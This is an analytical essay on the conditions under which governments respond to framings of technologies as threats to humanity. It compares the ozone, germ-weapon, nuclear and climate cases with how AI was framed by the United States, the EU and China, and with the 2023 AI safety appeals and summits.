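Uchaev and Kvartalnov's two main cases are both failures, and their argument has trouble explaining the success of the ozone negotiations. Those negotiations overlapped with the climate talks and involved many of the same governments, yet the governments did not decide that humanity could live with a thinning ozone layer. One possible explanation is that the ozone treaty required a change of chemicals but no change to the system of states. The obstacle would then be the remedy's threat to sovereignty. However,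 the Paris Agreement is weak even though it hardly threatens sovereignty.

Many scientists expect warming to cause severe harm but not to end humanity. An official who says that humanity will survive climate change may be "eternalizing" the threat, or may just be repeating what those scientists think.

### Early ignorance and late commitment

*A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) attributes weak rules to the collective action problem that states face over any new technology. States have different stakes in the technology because their capacities are unequal. A leading country has more to lose from a limit, while a lagging one may want access to the technology more than protection from it.

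By the time states know more about the technology, it is hard to remove, and they have become attached to the existing rules. Rabitz expects states to make those rules firmer without changing much of the substance. He illustrates this with nuclear power and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things for new purposes.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a military example of the same pattern. Its members made it permanent in 1995, and inspectors later gained wider powers, but the same five countries kept their special status. Nuclear safety followed a similar course. Eight years after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments agreed to a binding convention on the safety of nuclear power stations, but its duties were general and it set no penalties.

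Rabitz's theory explains why governments on good terms can still produce weak rules, which rivalry cannot explain. It also explains why timing matters. In 1946 American officials disagreed about whether the Soviet Union would need four years or twenty to build a bomb, and it was hard to design a bargain without knowing how long the American advantage would last.

The ozone treaty is the best evidence against the theory. Manufacturers had been using CFCs for about half a century when negotiators met in Montreal, so the chemicals were firmly locked in. Yet within three years, governments agreed to replace the treaty's 50% cut with a complete phase-out. Lock-in seems to depend heavily on whether people have an alternative.

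Better information doesn't always make agreement easier. In the formal model of technology races, states that discover they are far apart have less reason to take risks, because the leader is safe and the laggard can't catch up. But if they discover that they are close, each has more reason to cut corners. An inspection system that revealed a close race could therefore make it worse, unless it also helped the two sides agree to stop.

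### What the remedy costs, and who pays

The cost of the remedy fits the outcomes of the ten cases better than the level of rivalry does. Predicting failure when the remedy is expensive and success when it is cheap is right in nine cases, with nuclear winter as the exception. Predicting failure when rivalry is high and success when it is low or easing is right in only five, based on the level of rivalry when each appeal began and counting ozone as easing. Predicting failure every time would be right in six.

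These scores rest on rough ratings and deserve only limited weight, but the difference between the successes and the failures is hard to dismiss. The great powers could ban CFCs, germ weapons and other countries' atomic bombs without giving up much they valued. In the six failures, they would have had to give up fossil fuels, farmland, their own nuclear weapons or a possible lead in AI.

When the technology is a weapon, the burden of giving it up is hard to separate from rivalry. In 1946 the United States could have dismantled its few bombs cheaply, but doing so seemed dangerous because the Soviet Union had a large army and might build bombs of its own. The burden came largely from American fear of the Soviet Union, so the atomic case does little to show that the burden of a remedy matters more than rivalry. The environmental cases are better evidence, because replacing coal would have been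 expensive even without international rivalry.

Substitutes can make it easier to give something up, as American protection did for West Germany and Japan. But the change can take decades even after a good substitute exists. Solar and wind power became cheap during the 2010s, yet worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2024.

How much a country loses overall also matters less than who within it bears the loss. Around 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear arsenals that made germ weapons largely redundant, yet supporters of germ warfare lost in Washington and won in Moscow. Differences in domestic influence explain these opposite decisions better than rivalry does, since both countries faced a nuclear superpower.

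Domestic interests are one of Sears's own variables, so they are only partly a rival explanation. They also explain little about Stalin, who faced hardly any opposition at home. And interests can change during a negotiation, as the American CFC makers' did.

### How reliable the verdicts are

Belfield has doubts about the Biological Weapons Convention because of the Soviet programme, which he called the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. Counting the convention as a failure would lower the score for cost from nine to eight and raise the score for rivalry from five to six.

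Sears's classification of nuclear winter as a success is also doubtful. No treaty dealt with it directly, and the American and Russian arsenals probably remain large enough to cause it. The research may have influenced Gorbachev, but that falls far short of a response sufficient to neutralize the danger. If nuclear winter is also counted as a failure, cost again predicts nine outcomes correctly and rivalry seven. Always predicting failure would then get eight right, so rivalry would still not help predict the outcome.

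Belfield also objected that Sears had left out the control of anti-ballistic missiles. The 1972 treaty lasted thirty years and limited defences of doubtful value, so it supports the view that success depends more on how much states must give up than on how intense their rivalry is. But if the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to it without treating missile defence as a threat to humanity, the treaty is evidence about arms control rather than the humanity framing.

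The same problem affects some of the cases Sears counts as successes. A ban on germ weapons that serves American military interests counts as a successful appeal to humanity even if the appeal had little to do with the ban. Because Sears defines failure as the lack of a sufficient response, the verdicts are a more reliable guide to what governments did than to why they did it.

Other scholars would fill in the last column differently. Uchaev and Kvartalnov hold that no attempt to present nuclear weapons as a threat to humanity has succeeded so far, whereas Sears counts both non-proliferation and nuclear winter as successes. Some successes may also be temporary. In *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, Acton (2016) called the system for managing nuclear technology with both civilian and military uses "remarkably successful to date", but he thought it was under growing strain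 and the prospects for strengthening it were bleak.

Hobson and Corry criticize research on existential risk for its objectivism, which they attribute to the field's roots in positivism and rationalism and its limited contact with sociology and critical security studies. The criticism also applies to Sears's verdicts, because they depend on how large each danger was. Scientists can measure whether the treaty on the ozone layer worked, but people who disagree about the danger of AI will also disagree about what would count as success.

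Ten cases are too few to separate the effects of five yes-or-no factors, which can combine in 32 ways. At least 22 of those combinations have no example. The cases also aren't independent. Four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so the ten cover only six separate dangers.

Hindsight can also bias the table, because anyone who fills it in already knows the outcomes. It is easy to call CFCs cheap to replace now that companies have replaced them. Documents written before the outcome help correct for this. The papers of Nixon's advisers make the entry for germ weapons fairly secure, but industry forecasts from 1987 leave the entry for CFCs less certain.

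### Conditions that favour a humanity framing

The conditions below run roughly from the best supported to the worst. "Success" means a substantial response by governments, whatever their motives.

1. **The great powers can act without giving up much.** Non-proliferation, the ozone treaty and the American decision on germ weapons all support this, as do the six failures, whose remedies were all expensive. The Soviet Union is evidence against it, because it kept a germ warfare programme that it probably didn't need. So is the 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of useful missiles. The support is strong, though hindsight may exaggerate it.
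2. **The technology doesn't promise a decisive lead over a rival.** The failure to control the atomic bomb and the success with CFCs fit well. Warming and biodiversity loss are failures in which nobody stood to gain such a lead. This condition is strong for weapons, but meeting it is clearly not enough.
3. **The great powers remain in charge of their own affairs.** The four successes largely left them so, and the proposed atomic authority would not have. The Paris Agreement and the nuclear ban show that a remedy can respect sovereignty and still fail. Support is moderate.
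4. **A substitute exists or is in sight.** Ozone is the best case for this, followed by germ weapons. Clean energy is the main case against, since emissions kept rising after it became cheap. Support is moderate.
5. **Governments can detect cheating without exposing their secrets.** Inspections helped non-proliferation, satellites let each superpower check the other's missile defences, and fear of inspectors hurt the atomic plan. But governments agreed to the biological ban without inspections, and they can estimate carbon emissions fairly well without having reduced them enough. The evidence is moderate, and the condition probably matters most when cheating could bring a large advantage.
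6. **Powerful groups at home can live with restraint.** American industry's acceptance of CFC controls supports this, and so does the influence of Soviet weapons scientists in the opposite direction. Nixon's decision is a partial exception because he overruled his military chiefs. Support is moderate.
7. **The great powers are evenly matched and expect to stay that way.** The treaties of 1968 to 1972 fit, as does the failure of 1946, when one side had a monopoly. The ozone treaty fits too, but its terms had little to do with the military balance. The climate failures of the 1990s count against stability but not against equality, since the United States was far ahead. The evidence is suggestive but thin.
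8. **Leaders believe the danger is real.** The Antarctic ozone hole and Gorbachev's recollections support this. Oppenheimer, who understood the bomb and still gave up on international control, is evidence against it, as are the many leaders who accept climate science. Belief is weak as a sufficient condition. It may be necessary when the remedy is expensive, but governments gave up germ weapons and restricted the spread of nuclear weapons largely for selfish reasons.
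9. **Relations between the great powers are good.** The thaw of the late 1980s helped the ozone treaty a little. Against this, rivals agreed on two weapons treaties during the Vietnam War, and climate policy stalled when relations were at their best. This is the weakest of the nine.

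## AI as danger and as prize: what analyses of texts show

Sears's case study of AI starts in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that might escape human control, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat". Governments soon took an interest in AI for other reasons. In 2017 China adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2019 President Trump signed an order on maintaining American leadership in AI, with a section on protecting the country's advantage.

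Sears judged that the appeal on behalf of humanity had failed, which his theory attributes to national security arguments prevailing. Belfield recalls in *Nathan Sears* that Sears was already proposing a paper called "Artificial Intelligence and the Tragedy of Great Power Politics". The title echoes a well-known book by John Mearsheimer, in which he argues that states that only want to be safe end up competing for power.

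Sears defended his dissertation a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so his case covers years in which most leaders had little reason to think about machines that could kill everyone. The failure could therefore reflect inattention as much as rivalry. Several researchers have searched official documents and public statements for more direct evidence of how people framed AI.

### Threats, risks and normal politics

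Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, examined 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organizations, and the press. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. They took most of the codes from securitization theory and added others after a first reading.

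The results were sorted by three ways of talking about a danger. The last row of the table is an added example about an AI system that could help someone design a virus.

| | Threat language | Risk language | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to something's survival | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that people can measure and adjust |
| What the speaker wants | Defence against the danger | Better management and more resilience | The best trade-off with other goods |
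| What the language justifies | Secrecy and other exceptional measures | Precautions and safety margins | Compromise |
| The virus example | Keep the system from an enemy at any cost | Test every such system before release | Weigh the cost of testing against the benefits to medicine |

Risk language does not fit securitization theory neatly, because it need not name a threat to survival or call for extraordinary measures. Olaf Corry, one of the two critics of Sears's idea of existential security, argued in 2012 that risk language still differs from normal politics because it puts precaution ahead of ordinary trade-offs. A scholar who applies the theory more strictly could reply that a government that only asks for safety tests has not securitized anything.

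The clearest contrast in the study is between two official documents. One is President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. The other is a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that Congress created to advise it and the president. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of all the codings in the commission's report and 1.60% of those in the order. For "regulation" the figures were 3.34% and 20.32%. The commission also referred to China 696 times. (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite its interim report of November 2019, which seems short for so many mentions, so the count may come from the much longer final report of 2021.)

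The commission wrote mostly in threat language, with China as the threat. Biden's order used risk language, and "risk" alone accounted for 42.24% of its codings. The order treated national security as something to protect, but the dangers it listed were in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. It fits neither of Sears's two framings because it seeks to protect the nation but presents the technology as the danger.

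It is less clear how much these percentages reveal about attitudes, because some of the difference between the documents comes from the subjects they had to cover. The highest score for "militarization", 43.7%, went to *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, whose staff write background papers for members of Congress and do not campaign. A report on that subject has to discuss the armed forces. Likewise, a commission on national security will write about defence, and an order telling civilian agencies what to do will contain many rules.

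Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also considered whether the difference came from the change of president, since most of the threat language dated from Trump's first term and most of the risk language from Biden's. They left the question open, partly because Trump's December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government reads more like the texts from Biden's term.

The percentages also do not measure policy. The commission could only make recommendations, and its 696 mentions of China do not show whether anyone followed them. The Biden administration's order hardly touched on military matters, and someone who read only the order would miss one of the administration's most important decisions about AI, which was to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China a year earlier.

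### Scientists for humanity, defence bodies for the nation

Most of the scientific and technical texts named humanity as the thing to protect. The main examples were three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, and a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organization. Combining the referent object with the type of language gives four groups:

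| | Threat language | Risk language |
|---|---|---|
| The nation is to be protected | National Security Commission on AI | Biden's executive order |
| Humanity is to be protected | Center for AI Safety | International Dialogues on AI Safety |

Sears's theory is about a contest between the two groups on the left. The scientists at the Dialogues warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", but they thought joint research and prudent international governance could deal with most of them. A government could accept this view without declaring an emergency.

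The Center for AI Safety's statement is harder to classify. It calls for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it doesn't use the word "threat" or propose any particular measure. A word count would have labeled it as risk language. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read it as threat language because it mentions extinction, treats the matter as urgent and puts AI next to nuclear war. That reading is reasonable, but another coder might have disagreed, and the article reports no check of agreement between coders.

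The pattern had exceptions, and not everyone with expertise in AI adopted the humanity framing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote a long essay in 2024 that cast the United States as the defender of the "free world" against China. Project 2025, a conservative programme for government, also presented AI as a contest with the Chinese Communist Party.

The counts of paired codes suggest that the conversation about catastrophe, which centred on rules and control, was largely separate from the one about armies and enemies. "Catastrophic" appeared together with "control" 41 times and with "regulation" 19 times, but never with "militarization". "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. If the pattern holds beyond these texts, advocates of the two framings have seldom argued with each other openly, and defence officials may have ignored the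 framing of AI as a threat to humanity without rejecting it.

The word "humanity" in a statement by scientists shows that they made the claim, but not that a minister or legislature accepted it, under either the looser or the stricter test. To show acceptance, researchers need evidence about the listeners, such as votes, surveys or records of meetings.

### One vocabulary, three governments

The texts in that study were all American. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official documents from the United States, the European Union and China, dated 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. All three governments use words such as "safety" and "risk", and Guo and Zhang wanted to know whether the governments mean the same thing by them.

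They moved a window of 15 words through each set of texts and recorded which terms fell inside it together. To find out whether two terms *x* and *y* kept company more often than chance would predict, they calculated

NPMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂ [ P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) × P(*y*)) ] ÷ −log₂ P(*x*, *y*)

Here P(*x*) is the share of windows that contain *x*, and P(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both. The score is 0 if the terms appear together as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always appear together. Suppose that out of 1,000 windows, 100 contain "safety", 50 contain "health" and 20 contain both. The number expected to contain both by chance is 5, and the score is about 0.35.

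The links between terms form a network. Guo and Zhang counted how many other terms each term connects to, and took the best-connected term as a sign of what a government sees as the problem. They used a second measure, which gives more weight to links with central terms, to find the procedures or areas through which a government acts.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
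| Best-connected term | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety or security) |
| Terms central to enforcement | Conformity assessment, quality management | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
| Closest companions of "safety" | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Stability (0.24), testing (0.23) |
| What AI is, on this reading | A product to certify before sale | A system to make work better | Infrastructure to keep stable |

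Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. If so, a joint declaration on AI safety could commit the EU to certifying products, the United States to improving reliability and China to preserving social order. Governments could then fail to act together even if none of them feared the others, an explanation that would compete with Sears's.

The evidence is uneven, though. Each window holds 15 words, so a word that occurs once falls into 15 windows. In the American texts, "robustness" and "reliability" each fall into 15 windows, so each seems to occur only once. The finding that American officials think of safety as an engineering property therefore rests on a sentence or two. The Chinese link between *anquan* and stability rests on about nine uses of the word "stability". The European result is better supported, since "health" occurs 83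 times.

The choice of documents matters even more, as two studies of the American government show. In Guo and Zhang's American set, "safety" occurs only 26 times, and the most frequent terms include "automated system", "privacy" and "discrimination". None of the listed American terms is military or names another country. Guo and Zhang argue that rivalry cannot by itself explain why the three sets of rules differ, but civilian rules of this kind were unlikely to mention a rival. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells included a defence commission and found repeated mentions of China.

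Guo and Zhang go further and argue that governments aren't competing over a single asset, because each is dealing with a different object. This doesn't follow, since two governments can write very different rules for chatbots and still compete for the same chips and engineers. Governments with different ideas about safety can also reach an agreement on one narrow danger. The American and Soviet governments disagreed about most things but still agreed to limit missile launchers, which each side could count.

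### What China's government wants to keep safe

English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from attack. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both. A Chinese official who calls for AI *anquan* could mean preventing malfunctions, keeping out hackers, protecting the Communist Party's rule, or all three, and a translator has to pick one English word. Comparing word counts across languages is therefore risky. In Guo and Zhang's Chinese texts, *anquan* occurs 196 times, while in the European texts "safety" occurs 154 times and "security" 93 times.

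Guo and Zhang describe *anquan* as the one term that joins technical matters, such as models and data, to political ones, such as society and governance. Their own figures only partly support this. *Anquan* has more links than any other term in the Chinese network, but it doesn't seem to be the main bridge. On the standard measure of how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others, it scores 0.05, while "algorithm" scores 0.29 and "research and development" 0.30.

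Jinghan Zeng, a scholar of Chinese politics, has studied what China's government hopes to achieve by talking about AI in this way. *Artificial Intelligence and China's Authoritarian Governance* (Zeng 2020) calls the government's AI plan a gamble with the sources of its own legitimacy. The plan has to deliver a booming economy and a smooth social transition, and to prove that the party's values are superior. If AI puts many people out of work or spreads unwelcome ideas, it could weaken the party instead of strengthening it as intended.

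Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argued that the central government was presenting AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about technological backwardness, concern for the regime's survival and tension with other great powers made such language persuasive. Zeng thought this approach could backfire by turning China inward and harming the AI industry it was meant to help.

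*ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes how ChatGPT's success made Chinese officials fear that they were losing ground to the United States and that a chatbot might undermine the party's ideology. The government responded in part by regulating generative AI to keep order at home.

In this account, the referent object (the thing to be protected) is often the party's rule, not humanity or quite the nation. A government protecting its own rule can restrain and accelerate AI at the same time. Beijing can control what chatbots tell Chinese users while urging its companies to overtake American ones, because both policies protect the regime. China's strict chatbot rules are therefore weak evidence that its leaders accept the framing of AI as a threat to all humanity.

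Zeng's argument about mobilization also raises the question of whether officials believe what they say. If they call AI a matter of national survival because they want provinces and companies to invest, their speeches show what they expect to persuade that audience. They may also believe the claim, but counting words can't establish whether they do. The same caution applies to American officials who want a larger budget and to scientists who want attention for their research.

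### Why the same power attracts and frightens

Military writers can see AI as both a danger and a prize. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article from a US Marine Corps university press, argues that conventional military frameworks cannot contain or manage artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human thinking in all areas. It also calls such AI the ultimate asymmetric weapon, one that would surpass even nuclear precedents.

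It makes sense to describe AI as both a danger and a prize, because both descriptions start from its capability. A system that could outplan every army and break into any computer might overpower all of humanity if nobody controlled it, but a government that did control it might overpower its rivals. A scientist who tells a general how capable such a system would be therefore describes both a danger to everyone and something the general would like to have.

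Evidence that AI is powerful raises *F*, the loss from falling behind, as well as the expected harm from racing. The earlier inequality left out this effect on *F*. Suppose a warning convinces the leaders of the selfish state, which held back when the comparison was 3 against 5, that AI is much more powerful than they thought. The added chance of catastrophe rises from 5% to 10%, but *F* rises from 10 to 40. The comparison becomes 12 against 10, and the state races. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a truthful warning could backfire.

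A warning that nobody could control the system might also raise the estimated chance of catastrophe to 10%, but it would make a lead worth less, since a government gains little from being first to build something it can't control. If *F* fell from 10 to 5, the comparison would be 1.5 against 10.

Germ weapons are the historical parallel. Their unpredictability put off Nixon's advisers, while Soviet scientists tried to engineer more useful germs. Governments that hear that AI is uncontrollable could likewise give it up or fund research on how to control it. Successful research would reduce the danger to humanity but also make AI more attractive as a weapon.

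## The 2023 appeals and how their audiences received them

The events of 2023 provide some evidence of how audiences responded, which word counts cannot show. In March, an open letter asked AI companies to pause their largest projects. By early November, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, and 28 countries had endorsed a declaration at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain.

| Event | Speaker | Threat named | Asked for | Obtained in 2023 |
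|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March | Researchers and business people | Loss of control, replacement by machines, propaganda, lost jobs | Six months without training anything stronger than GPT-4, or a government moratorium | Neither |
| Extinction statement, 30 May | Researchers and heads of AI companies | Extinction | Priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Endorsement by several leaders |
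| UN Security Council, 18 July | Secretary-General Guterres | Terrorism, war, disinformation, "existential risks" later | A new UN body, and a ban on weapons that kill without human control | An advisory board |
| Speech to the European Parliament, 13 September | Ursula von der Leyen | Extinction | The AI Act, a scientific panel, minimum global standards | A political deal on the AI Act |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 18 October | Xi Jinping | "Unpredictable risks", exclusion from technology | Human control, testing by level of risk, an end to exclusive groups | Circulation at the UN |
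| Executive order, 30 October | President Biden | Fraud, bias, lost jobs, risks to national security | Reports on the largest models, work by federal agencies | Both, without a new law |
| Bletchley summit, 1–2 November | British government | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Shared research and further meetings | Both, plus voluntary testing |

### A pause and a sentence

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, eight days earlier. The pause was to be verifiable and cover all the main developers. If the laboratories couldn't arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, outside experts would help write safety rules strict enough to make new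 systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

Fortune (2023) reported that the letter had more than 1,100 signatories when it became public on 29 March. By 5 May it had 27,565. The signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and the president of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

The signatories blamed a race between companies and said "unelected tech leaders" should not decide whether to risk losing control of civilization. They did not mention any foreign country, so the letter did not address the concerns of a defence official worried about China.

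The Future of Life Institute responded two days after the letter's publication in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It argued that nobody would win by launching an uncontrollable system, and that six months was too short for another country to catch up. This amounts to claiming that *F*, the loss from falling behind in the earlier inequality, is close to zero. The argument is reasonable for a six-month pause but weakens as the pause gets longer, and the institute accepted that the safety work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

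The institute cited the Asilomar conference of 1975 as a precedent. Biologists there agreed on rules for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, after some had already halted such experiments because of possible hazards. Asilomar shows that scientists can stop voluntarily, but these biologists were mostly restricting their own research, and no large industry depended on it yet. In 2023, companies had billions of dollars at stake.

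The Center for AI Safety asked for much less in its one-sentence extinction statement of 30 May, which named a priority but proposed no measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, though they had not signed the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors at Chinese universities as signatories, and notes that Meta's leaders did not sign.

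The organizers mainly wanted to make the subject respectable. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble about opening up discussion of AI's most severe risks. The online announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* expressed hope of moving these risks further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas people can discuss without seeming extreme. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*.

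In the press release, Hendrycks went further and said AI needed the same level of effort the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. That effort had included treaties, inspections and decades of failed negotiations, and he didn't specify which parts of it he wanted to repeat. The release also cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, but did not include how high they ranked that danger among other problems.

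### The Security Council's first meeting on AI

Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI as a signature event of Britain's presidency in July 2023. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told members that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". According to the record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), he welcomed calls for a new UN body inspired by the atomic energy agency, the civil aviation agency and the climate panel. These models differ greatly, since the atomic energy agency inspects nuclear plants while the climate panel only assesses research.

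Guterres also gave three reasons why AI would be harder to govern than earlier dangerous technologies. Powerful models were already widely available, people could move them around the world almost without trace, and private companies led the field. On the day he spoke, Meta released Llama 2, a model that people could download and run on their own computers.

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had signed the pause letter, was the only speaker to say that AI could cause human extinction. He stressed that this was his personal view and asked the Council to consider setting up a working group. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, did not mention extinction, although Amodei, his company's chief executive, had signed the statement seven weeks earlier. Clark warned about misuse and unpredictable behaviour, and wanted governments to learn how to test AI systems. He said that any approach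 starting with "grand policy ideas" but no good measurements would fail.

None of the five permanent members used the words "extinction" or "existential". Some of the ten elected members came closer:

- Mozambique called for a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk.
- Ecuador wanted a legally binding framework, and asked how people could ensure that AI's discoveries "will serve us rather than destroy us".
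- Ghana called for restraints on national ambitions for dominance. Its delegate recalled that when states sought an advantage from atomic weapons, others worked to cancel it out.
- Albania described those who warned of a danger to civilization as "more alarmist".
- Brazil cautioned the Council not to "overly securitize" AI and preferred the General Assembly, where every country has a seat.
- The United Arab Emirates wanted common rules before it was too late, but warned that rigid ones could hold back emerging countries.

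Mozambique came closest to accepting an extraordinary measure, but its position depended on evidence that its delegate did not think existed yet. Most of these countries also had little to give up, since none was close to building the most capable systems. Governments without nuclear weapons had likewise found it easiest to support a nuclear ban.

Russia, one of the three great powers by Sears's test, opposed any supranational body to oversee AI. Its delegate said the main source of danger was "unscrupulous champions of AI" in Western democracies, and accused American intelligence services of interfering with technology companies. He also argued that nobody had yet fully assessed what AI could do, and that working out the risks would probably take years. The meeting ended after about two hours without a decision.

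### Washington

The American delegate, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, talked about misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and human rights abuses. He said no country should use AI "to censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". Arab News' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023) opened with this warning and China's statement that AI should not become a "runaway horse".

DeLaurentis cited voluntary guidelines for managing risk and Biden's 4 May meeting with AI companies as evidence that the United States was acting. Three days after the Council met, the White House announced that seven companies had promised to test their systems before release and share information about dangers. The administration was treating the companies as partners in managing a risk that the pause letter had blamed on the race between them.

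Congress held hearings but didn't pass a law limiting the training of AI systems. Altman told a Senate committee in May that the government should license the most powerful models. In June Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, called for rules to make AI safe. He also warned that the Chinese Communist Party could get ahead and write the rules itself, which was a reason not to slow American companies down.

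Biden's order of 30 October went further than the voluntary promises by requiring companies to notify the government when they trained models above a certain threshold of computing power, and to share the results of safety tests. The threshold was higher than most estimates of the computing power used to train GPT-4, so the rule mainly concerned future systems. The order included evasion of human control among the dangers it associated with the most capable models. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider the order exceptional in that it singled AI out from other risks, even while relying on familiar forms of regulation.

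The reporting rule was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law that gives presidents special powers over industry. The rule was the closest any Western government came in 2023 to an extraordinary measure against the dangers of its own companies' AI. But Biden used the power to collect information and did not stop anyone from training a model. And because the law exists to protect American national defence, he had to justify even a rule that might benefit people everywhere on national grounds.

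Two days after the order, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London about what counted as an existential threat. She accepted that AI might endanger humanity's existence, but she gave the word "existential" a second meaning by also applying it to harms that felt existential to the people who suffered them. One of her examples was an older man who lost his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm. It is hard to see how the ordinary regulation that can deal with a faulty health insurance algorithm could also deal with extinction.

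### London and Brussels

On the day the pause letter became public, the British government published a plan for regulating AI that stressed innovation and created no new regulator. By June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was planning a summit on AI safety. In a speech on 26 October he quoted the extinction statement and said people might one day lose control of AI completely. But he said people did not need to lose sleep over this now and that Britain would not rush to regulate.

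Sunak treated the warning as a matter for a head of government and put political effort into it. He also invited China, despite objections from members of his own party. He chose research, testing and diplomacy, which suited a danger he considered serious but unlikely and did not require Britain to restrict its companies.

Ministers from the United States and China endorsed the same declaration at Bletchley on 1 November. The signatories recognized the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. They agreed to study the risks together and to develop policies in their own countries, while accepting that their approaches might differ. The declaration contained no limits on training, no penalties and no mention of extinction.

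The summit produced some practical results. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, and Bengio, who had signed both 2023 appeals, agreed to lead an international report on the science. On the second day, several governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models, but the agreement was voluntary and China did not join it. The 1988 Toronto climate conference similarly led to new scientific institutions but no emergency measures.

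European Commission president von der Leyen had already read the extinction statement in full to the European Parliament on 13 September, in her *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023). She warned that AI was moving faster than its developers had expected and called for a global scientific panel modelled on the one for climate. She also announced that AI start-ups would be able to train their models on Europe's supercomputers.

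Earlier in the same speech, she had called keeping a European edge in important new technologies "an economic and national security imperative". She saw no conflict between these aims, and there need not be one if the start-ups are making safe products. But a government that seriously expected extinction would probably think hard before helping more companies train models.

Her main request, the EU's AI Act, also predated the appeals. She had promised such a law before taking office, and the Commission had proposed it in 2021. Negotiators later added duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The warnings may have helped, although ChatGPT's success gave negotiators an obvious reason to cover such models anyway.

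### Beijing

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not run away "like a wild horse" and that humankind needed "the ability to press the pause button at critical moments". No other permanent member spoke so directly about losing control. But Zhang did not call for a pause or say who should decide when one was needed. In the same speech he accused certain developed countries of seeking "technological hegemony" by building exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' progress.

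China's government combined similar claims in October. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum for China's Belt and Road investment programme, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) referred to risks that required a "global response". The ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) says AI governance "bears on the future of humanity", but gives development and security equal weight. It asks developers to keep AI under human control and recommends testing based on risk level. The ministry also opposed exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain.

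China's chip supply was an immediate concern for its government. On 17 October, the day before Xi's speech, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Chinese officials must have drafted the initiative earlier, but American chip restrictions had already been in force for a year. A Chinese leader could sincerely fear losing control of AI and still see the initiative as a way to rally other countries against the restrictions. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023) asked the UN to circulate the initiative's text to every member state.

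The chip restrictions are the best evidence from 2023 for Sears's theory. They were the year's toughest government limit on the computing power available for AI, and the American government justified them as a way to keep advanced chips from China's military. No government put a comparable limit on its own companies to protect humanity. The restrictions started before the pause letter, though, so they do not show that officials considered the appeal and chose national security instead.

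China was willing to discuss AI risks with the United States despite their rivalry, but neither government had offered to give anything up. At Bletchley, China's vice-minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, said that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI, and his government still endorsed the declaration. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that month on Chinese officials' remarks about starting government talks on AI with the United States.

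### Companies and critics

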